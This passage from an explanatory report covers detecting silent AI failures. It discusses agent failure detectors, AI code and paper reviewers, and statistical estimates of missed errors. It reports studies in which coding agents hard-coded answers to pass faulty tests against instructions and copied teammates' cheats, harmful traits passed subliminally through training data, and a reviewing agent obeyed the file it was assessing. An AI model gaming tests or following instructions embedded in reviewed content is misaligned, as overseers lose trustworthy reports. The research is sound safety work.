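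The best detector correctly classified 98% of the stock market test runs and 95% of the research runs. Always answering "anomalous" would have scored a little over 60%. A detector trained only on normal runs reached 96% and 90%, which is useful because a company may have few labelled failures to train on.

However, the labels ignore whether the final answer was right, so an anomalous run is not necessarily a wrong one. A run that took the expected path but reported the wrong amount for the chairs, €18,400.00, would count as normal, while one that searched twice and found the correct amount would count as anomalous. The detector's task was also easy in some respects. It could see the step and tool-call counts, which rise when an agent repeats itself, and repetition was part of the definition of an anomaly. Runs with a recorded error were not silent.

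The best detector missed 13 of 438 anomalous stock market runs and 1 of 86 research runs. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to be short and to leave the expected path without repeating a step or recording an error. These runs are the closest to silent failures, so the detector's high accuracy is a poor guide to how many silent failures a company would catch.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran a stricter test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. They scored failure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

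| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Verdict of an AI judge | 0.433 |

The detector measured how far a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, were from those in successful runs. A company that uses a model through another company's API usually can't see these activations. Counting the steps gave about three-quarters of the detector's improvement over guessing, so a detector that doesn't beat a step count may have learned little else. Simple signals such as transcript length can also mislead, since failed runs had longer transcripts than successful ones for the airline but slightly shorter ones for the shop.

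The AI judge called 99% of the runs failures, and even its stated probabilities were no better than chance. A successful run and a failed one can both end with a polite handover to a human colleague, so the conversation may not reveal what happened in the database.

Many of the failed runs also contained a tool error. When Naagarajan and Streif excluded those runs, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). Activations, the best signal, were therefore weak at detecting failures without a tool error, which are the ones a company most needs to find.

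Detection is even harder when failures are rare. With an alarm threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures, so in 1,000 runs with 10 failures, it would catch about 6 and raise 99 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a detector should be used to prioritize runs for human review, not to replace that review.

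Companies also want to know which step went wrong. In three of the tests, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and such failures are labeled at the step where the agent stopped. The researchers replayed the runs in one large set and could find a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. Among those 66, the rule was little better than chance at picking that step. Anyone who sells a tool for finding the faulty step should report how much it improves on this rule.

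The experiments used single agents, mostly running an older 8-billion-parameter model, and about 90% of the main test runs failed. It is unclear how well the results apply to chains of agents, where the agent that took the faulty step may have a record that looks normal.

### When agents copy a teammate's cheat

Agents that share a record of finished work can also copy each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code for particular test inputs to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

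When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the tests had accepted it. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The faulty test therefore let a bad program through and also added its approval to what the next agents read.

A rejected cheat can still be a bad example for later agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would have helped.

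Agents may treat the label as permission to copy, since they often cited the acceptance as their reason. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the code also shows agents how to pass a test they can't pass honestly, which would explain why so many still copied it.

Warnings from honest agents helped most before the tests had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's code had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. In 256-agent networks without such labels, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. Three rounds after its cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem if honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

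What agents pass on also affects which errors spread. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Short notes may keep a bad example from spreading, but they can also leave out a warning, such as one about a smudged decimal point.

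The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that a later agent can refuse to pass on an error. This does not mean that Anthropic's models are generally safer in teams, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

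All the tasks were programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Such high rates are unlikely in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually passes. But faulty tests do occur, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed.

### Output that becomes training data

A cheat in a shared record affects the agents that read that record. If a company trains a new model on AI output, the output can still affect the model after the original text is gone, and those effects may not be visible in the text.

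Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

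Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Another teacher model had learned from insecure code to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed figures with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. Its student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of open questions, while the original model gave none. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, the trained models from which developers make specialised versions. Some mathematics explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change d in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a given set of inputs, its outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student starts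 from the same original model and takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, its parameters change in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, therefore never pulls the student away from the teacher's change and usually pulls it closer. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The proof covers one small step, whereas real training takes many, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

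*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, found that the transfer of preferences from teacher to student models depends largely on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different text. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly removed the effect. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it too, so it may be uncommon when companies mix data from many sources.

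In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a model did not pick up the trait when it was shown the number lists without being trained on them. The payment agent is therefore unlikely to pick up hidden traits by reading another agent's invoice records. But if the company used those records to train a new model, a clerk could compare every amount with its scanned page, find no errors and still approve data that carries an unwanted trait. The company would have to test the trained model's behavior to find the trait, and it could lower the risk by choosing a different base model from the one that wrote the records.

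## AI reviewers as a substitute for human ones

People can't read everything that AI models write for machines, but another model can. Anthropic's AI classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. That result doesn't justify leaving all reviewing to a model, because the classifier only had to recognise danger. Someone who reviews an invoice program has to judge whether it does what the company wants.

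### How an AI reviewer works

Suppose the furniture supplier has one model write its price function and another review it. Software gives the reviewing model the supplier's request, the new code and instructions on what counts as a fault. The reviewer may also be able to open the rest of the project, run the code and write its own tests. It returns comments, a verdict or both. If it rejects the code, the software can block the change or send the comments to the first model.

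An AI reviewer's verdict is itself structured data, so it can be invalid. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 810 reviews from three Claude models. The software could not read the verdict in 15 of them, and the researchers counted those as rejections. A company should probably do the same, since treating unreadable verdicts as approvals would let unreviewed code through.

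An AI reviewer that is allowed to run code may not test the code it was given. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs. It rejected all 157 faulty ones, but also 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the program as submitted just once, so it seems to have reached its verdicts almost entirely by reading the code.

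### Errors planted in research papers

Some of the best data on AI reviewers' catch rates come from tests on scientific papers. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors in ten psychology papers, GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. The seven errors that no system found were all cases of missing text. For example, one paper was missing its statement that it reported every measure and every exclusion.

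GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. With extra reasoning turned off, the model made 704 comments and found only 66 errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were misreports of cited papers, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general faults, such as a contradiction between a paper's summary and its main text. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that four of the 12 AI systems caught.

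| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

The first two rows use the same model and instructions, but the model could run code only in Claude Code. Running code helped it catch errors in numbers and mathematics, which a short program can check, but made little difference for general faults. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, uses models from three companies and always looks up the cited papers. Claude Code could have looked them up too, but it never did. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors without looking anything up, probably because its training had covered more of that literature.

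The instructions mattered more than the tools. Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and 61% when given 978 lines of instructions. With the single sentence, it wrote no programs to check anything. Human code reviewers also found far more security flaws when asked to look for them.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered copies of the papers were clearly false. Mathematics was the exception, with 30% of flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of the flags, not of the sound passages, so they can't be combined with the catch rates to calculate d′. AI models did most of the scoring, and a person checked the catches for only one paper.

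### Wrong code that passes its tests

An AI code reviewer often checks code after the tests have run, so it sees mainly the faults that the tests missed. Shen and colleagues gave their three models 90 agent-written patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the benchmark's original tests, but stronger tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the project and run code. They worked at three effort settings, which control how much a model does before it answers.

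| | Caught, low effort | Caught, medium effort | Caught, high effort | False alarms, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% | 11% |

Opus at high effort has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7. If 17% of incoming patches are wrong, as in the larger collection of Django patches, and a company accepts only those Opus approves, about 9% of the patches it accepts will still be wrong. A review costs about 12 cents, so this is a cheap way to nearly halve the share of wrong patches.

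Reviewers who accepted a wrong patch may not always have made a mistake. An AI model assessed whether the original bug report required the behavior that the failing test checked. It found that the report clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not for 32. Opus at high effort accepted only one of those six. Across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong, so a company that reads only the verdicts would miss that information.

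*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers had found half of them before the code was merged, and people discovered the other half only afterwards. Claude Opus 5's five most serious comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed. On this sample, people and the AI together would have found about 82% of the bugs.

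That figure depends on the researchers' choice to use equal numbers of each kind. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody found, and it doesn't measure false alarms. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. But the best score on the public projects rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026, so older results may be a poor guide to current models.

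Catch rates also vary a lot between benchmarks, so a supplier of review software can easily choose one on which its product scores better. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), even the strongest agents detected only about a third of known defects, and the commercial product Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%.

### Faults fixed and faults introduced

A reviewer that can rewrite code may also break it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one.

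| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 72% to 90%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered the share for Claude's programs from 91% to 83%. In the cases the researchers read, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones replaced a working design. One of Claude's fixes only removed stray formatting that had stopped the testing software from reading the program.

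Whether such a review helps depends on how many drafts are faulty to begin with. If p is again the share of faulty outputs, f the share of those that the reviewer fixes and b the share of working outputs that it breaks, the review does more good than harm when

p × f > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (f + b)

For Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, f is 79% and b is 6%, so the review does more good than harm if more than about 7% of the drafts are faulty. For GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude, the threshold is 29%, but only 9% of Claude's drafts were faulty, so that review did net harm. Better writers therefore need more careful reviewers. If only 5% of GPT-5.5's drafts were faulty, and f and b stayed the same, even Claude's review would do net harm. A company could avoid much of this harm by having the reviewer comment without rewriting, or by running the tests again after the review.

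When a reviewer only comments, the writer can ignore the comments. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. In 15 of those 18 cases, the writer kept its correct answer. The self-reviewer made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3. The other reviewer significantly improved accuracy, but self-review did not.

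### Whether to add a different model

A company that wants a second review can ask the same model again or use a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%.

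It isn't clear that the difference between the models caused this gain. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may have been the better reviewer. A weaker model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also warns that the records of Claude's reviews contain no original model output and could not be verified.

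Litvak's results agree with those for the mixed pair. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100. But a company that rejects whatever any reviewer flags also gets every reviewer's false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 6% of sound changes, and do so independently, together they will reject 17%.

Reviews from different AI models also overlap more than reviews from different people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and related journals. When two criticisms came from different AI models, they made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% when they came from two people. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which probably concentrated them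 on the most obvious problems.

### Concerns that people raise and AI reviewers miss

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 Turbo's code reviews with human reviews of the same code in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. ChatGPT matched 45 of the 447 useful human comments (10%), or 103 (23%) counting cases where it identified the same problem but was vague or suggested a different solution.

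ChatGPT also made many comments that people had not. The researchers inspected 292 of these and judged about 40% meaningful. In one, ChatGPT identified a real bug in a program that was supposed to shorten a list of failed website renewals but saved the result over the list of successful ones. About a quarter of the comments the researchers could assess were wrong or irrelevant. The rest were generic, mostly requests that the developer double-check the change or consider others. The model is now old and was given only one file at a time.

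A match rate of 10% may be better than it sounds, because human reviewers seldom make the same points either. In Kim and colleagues' test, a single AI reviewer made 27% of the points a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer made 26%. Crupi and colleagues had no second human reviewer for comparison, so their result doesn't show that a person would have matched more of the comments.

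Replacing every human reviewer with AI would still lose much of what they catch. Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' points, although they commented on the same parts of the papers in 83% of cases. Human reviewers had not raised 26% of the AI reviewers' points, and about four-fifths of those new points were correct. Overall, the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct only 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

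The largest gap comes from agent instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run. Machines act on these files, but they are written in prose, and no compiler or test suite can check whether an instruction is sensible. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* that about 72% of 2,870 pull requests that changed such files received no substantive review of those changes. They then had three coding agents review 446 pull requests in which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns. The table shows how many of these concerns each agent also raised.

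| Concern | Raised by people | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| A command or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The instruction is too trivial to be useful | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule or file should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
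| All concerns, including other types | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together the agents covered 6.9% of the concerns. They raised very few of those about whether an instruction should exist. The best two agents raised about 5% of these, slightly above their overall rates. The agents did worst on trivial instructions and references to things that did not exist. In one case, a file mentioned a nonexistent folder, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folders correctly.

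Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are structurally blind to concerns that need judgment. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that the agents hardly examined the files. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters. The agents may have concentrated on the code, since they used their standard review functions and 69% of the pull requests in the wider sample changed other files too. More specific instructions might help, as they did with the scientific papers.

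An agent can also load the file it is reviewing as instructions to itself, and better instructions may not fix this. In several cases, the agents obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess. If the furniture supplier's file said that agents must never question discounts, the reviewer might follow that rule instead of objecting to it.

### Preference for AI-written work

An AI reviewer may also favor work by AI models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company asked a model to choose between the model's own draft and a clerk's correction, the company could end up with the worse version.

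It is unclear whether models favor their own work in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text beyond a general preference for AI-written text. It also cites an experiment in which 20 AI judges compared their own answers with equally good ones from another model. Eight judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. If the bias is mostly a taste that models share, using another company's model as the reviewer won't remove it.

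The bias probably matters less for code and data than for prose. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), it is clearest when models judge the quality of free text, and weak or absent when they decide whether to accept a correction that a program can verify. A test of the price function gives the same result regardless of who wrote it.

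### Judgments that still need a person

An AI reviewer can compare the price function with the supplier's request, but not with requirements the supplier left out. Somebody at the company has to decide whether the discount starts at ten chairs or eleven, and whether an order for −4 chairs is a legitimate return. Once those answers are written down, a model or an ordinary test can check every later change against them. Without those answers, an AI reviewer may repeat the writer's mistake, as the reviewer roles in agent frameworks did when they approved insecure code that followed the plan.

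People also have to decide whether a known defect matters. The 111 reviews that described a defect and then accepted the patch suggest a useful division of labor, in which the AI lists possible defects and a person who knows the customers decides which ones should block the change. This would take much less time than reading all the code, but the person would not see the defects the AI missed.

Reading the AI's list first may make those defects harder to find, as it seems to have done for the developers who started from ChatGPT's review. Reviewers of important changes should therefore write down their own concerns before opening the AI's comments. In 109 of 139 pull requests where both people and an AI had reviewed an AI-written instruction file, people raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed.

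## Measuring a silent failure rate

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew which outputs were faulty because they had planted the faults or had an answer key. A company that uses AI to fill its payment database has neither. It has to estimate from indirect evidence how many of last month's 10,000 accepted records are wrong.

### Why logs don't show the rate

A log contains the events that programmers told the software to record. A crash or a rejected file produces an entry, but the payment program logs the wrong amount, €18,400.00, exactly as it would log the right one. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an illustrative example. Somebody asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and an AI model writes a query that counts the rows with that state in the location column. The query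 returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs without an error, so the log looks normal.

Some failures leave no log entry. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, a new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, so there was no log to search. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied the scheduled jobs access to the drive. The operating system also blocked the tools that the operator used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

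The failures in the study stayed silent for up to 60 days before somebody found them. Wu points out that the study can't include failures that are still silent.

People also seldom check outputs that nobody flagged, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients who are scanned for cancer. Doctors then biopsy some of them to find out who has it.

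| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But most patients with a normal scan had no biopsy. If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 50/75 × 100 = 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 5/40 × 400 = 50 among the normal ones. The scan would then have caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

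A company can make the same correction if it checks some of the records that its reviewer approved. But the result is unstable when the check finds few faults. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected catch rate would be 77%, and with one cancer, 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

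*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, the study of insecure code written by AI agents, made no such correction. The researchers inspected only results that their automatic checks had flagged, so the silent failure rate they found, 16.5% of runs, is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the full rate.

### Planted errors

A company can measure its reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. If the reviewer catches x of n planted errors, the estimated catch rate is h = x/n, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly

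h ± 1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / n)

If the company plants 40 wrong invoice records and its clerk catches 24, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with an interval from 45% to 75%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 55% and 65%. The formula for these intervals works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%, where exact methods are better.

The company can use her catch rate to estimate how many real faults she missed from the number she found. If she reviewed every record and found 30 real faults, there were probably about 30/0.6 = 50, so she missed about 20. Given the interval for her catch rate, she could have missed anywhere from 10 to 37. Without the planted errors, the company could not tell whether there were 50 faults and she caught 60% of them, or 100 and she caught 30%. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect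 sampling inspection*, make this point about any single inspector whose catch rate is unknown.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this with code that describes computer circuits. Twelve AI models reviewed 42 designs, once with a fault that another AI had made by accident and once with a planted fault that changed a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A swapped operator may stand out more than an AI's accidental mistake, which sits in code that looks right throughout. A company that estimated its miss rate from such planted faults would expect less than a third of its actual misses.

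Planted errors can be easier to repair as well. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra et al., 2026) studied 917 programming students who received faulty AI-written code. Their first response solved the problem 90% of the time when the first fault they met was planted, and 51% of the time when it was natural. But the software planted a fault only when the AI's code had been correct, which usually meant that the student had described the task well. The students also knew from failed tests that something was wrong, so the experiment measured repair rather than detection.

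The difference can also go the other way. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that AI models had more trouble repairing artificial security flaws than real ones. The bias in a planted-error estimate therefore depends on how the planted errors were made.

One precaution is to test whether planted errors look natural. *WitnessGym* (2026) had two AI judges compare 700 planted bugs with 700 historical ones from the same projects, without telling them which were which, and concluded that the planted bugs resembled the real ones. It also added conspicuous clues to some planted bugs to check that the judges would notice a difference if there was one. This test rules out only crude planting, because two bugs can look equally natural and still differ in how hard they are to find.

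Errors copied from past incidents are realistic, but they may test only for failures the company has already learned to catch. Wu's checks caught all 16 faults in a deliberate attack on the assistant, but only after Wu added checks for weaknesses the attack exposed. Ten of the 16 faults replayed known incidents, so the result is weak evidence that the checks would catch a new kind of failure.

The number of errors the company plants also matters, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that volunteers in the search experiment by Wolfe's group missed 16% of targets when 10% of the images had one, and about twice that share when 1% did. If 1% of records are naturally wrong and the company plants enough errors to raise this to 10%, its clerk will probably look more careful than she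 normally is.

Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their test mammograms so slowly that cancer stayed rare. They gave each one a fictitious name and history, and none of the radiologists reported noticing that a case was out of place. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on a test case was told that it was a test. A company would also have to stop a planted invoice before anyone paid it. Adding cases this slowly limits the sample size. With 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% miss rate in the clinic is about 17% to 43%.

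Tests can also wrongly label outputs as faulty. Mahmud first counted six working circuits as faulty because quirks in the simulator made them fail their tests. These six accounted for half of all the apparent misses until he removed them. A reviewer can also flag a faulty output for the wrong reason, such as when a clerk rejects a record over its date format without noticing that the amount is wrong. One model flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Reviewers should therefore have to say what is wrong with each output they flag.

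### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers who check the same records separately can provide an estimate without planted errors. Suppose one finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 faults, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If she also found 60% of all the faults, there are 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated number of faults, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. Together the reviewers saw 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so about 4 remain.

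Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers adopted it to estimate the faults left after an inspection. The paper also gives a variant for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which comes to 39.8 in this example.

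The estimate is too low when both reviewers find the same easy faults. Suppose the records contain another 20 faults that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because the invoices are misleading. One reviewer would still find 30 faults and the other 24, with 18 found by both. The formula would still give 40, but the true number would be 60. The company would expect 4 remaining faults when there were 24.

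Real reviewers show the same problem in a milder form. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one review by Claude found 56 and one by another company's model found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 102 errors in total. The two reviews found 85 different errors, so a company that relied on the formula would expect 17 more, but 65 were still undetected. Independent reviews would have had only about 24 errors in common.

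Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the first reviewer checks mostly large invoices and the second mostly small ones, they will find few of the same faults. The estimate will also be too high if they describe one fault in different words and the company counts it twice. If the company recognised only 15 of the 18 shared faults, the formula would give 48.

More reviewers improve the estimate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count patients this way, recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no version of the method was accurate enough for software inspections with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low. Few companies will pay four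 people to read the same records, and with two it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used a lower-bound formula for whooping cough cases because mild ones are less likely to appear in any of the records.

Sometimes nobody can tell which faults the reviewers have in common. Gadrich and Katriel show that the number of faults each reviewer finds in each batch can be enough. Their estimate of the average number of faults per batch is

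λ = r̄₁ × r̄₂ / S₁₂

where r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the reviewers' average counts and S₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how far their counts rise and fall together. Averages of 3 and 2.4 with a covariance of 1.8 give 4 faults per batch.

This method needs much more data. In simulations of 100 batches with a true average of 10, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 2.5. The method also assumes that faults fall randomly across batches. If one batch comes from a bad scanner, both reviewers will find more faults in it, which raises the covariance and makes the estimate too low.

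### A random audit

The most direct method is to check a random sample of accepted outputs, including ones nobody found suspicious, against their sources. If an auditor finds 3 wrong records in 300, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

Finding none does not mean that there are none. If a share q of all records is wrong, the chance that 300 random records are all right is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so a rate above 1% would be unlikely to produce a clean sample. For n records, the upper limit is approximately

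q = 3 / n

*Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the company with 10,000 accepted records audits 300 and finds no errors, about 100 of the 10,000 could still be wrong. The auditor would have to check 3,000 records and find no errors to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The rule assumes that the auditor catches every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for side effects of medicines, advises asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no events. If a is the share of faults the auditor catches, the limit becomes 3/(n × a). An auditor who catches half the faults can therefore show only that the rate is below about 2%.

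An auditor who only reads the output may catch fewer than half of the errors. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that software inspections caught a median of 30% of faults, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. At 30%, a clean audit of 300 gives an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate, and at 8.5% the limit is almost 12%. The auditor should therefore use a better method than the original reviewer, such as retyping the values from the scanned page. The company can plant a few errors in the audit to measure a, the share of errors the auditor catches.

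Some audits can compare the final result with the correct one and ignore how the output looks. Naagarajan and Streif could do this for their customer service runs because the simulated tasks came with the correct final state of the database. A company has to work out the correct result for each record in the sample, which makes audits expensive.

### Hidden tests

A company can check code with tests that the code's author never saw. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will use such tests to compare people who repair security flaws with and without an AI's help.

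Each participant receives a faulty Python program and visible tests, which they can run as often as they like. Some of the tests check that the program works, and others try a specific attack. When the participant submits the final version, the software runs a second set of tests, called "Ghost Tests", once and doesn't show the result. These try other ways to exploit the same flaw. The researchers check in advance that correct repairs pass the Ghost Tests and that the original program fails them. Each participant repairs two programs with the AI and two without it, and each program appears in both conditions, so differences in skill should largely cancel out.

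The silent failure rate among submissions that look finished is

submissions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones / submissions that pass the visible tests

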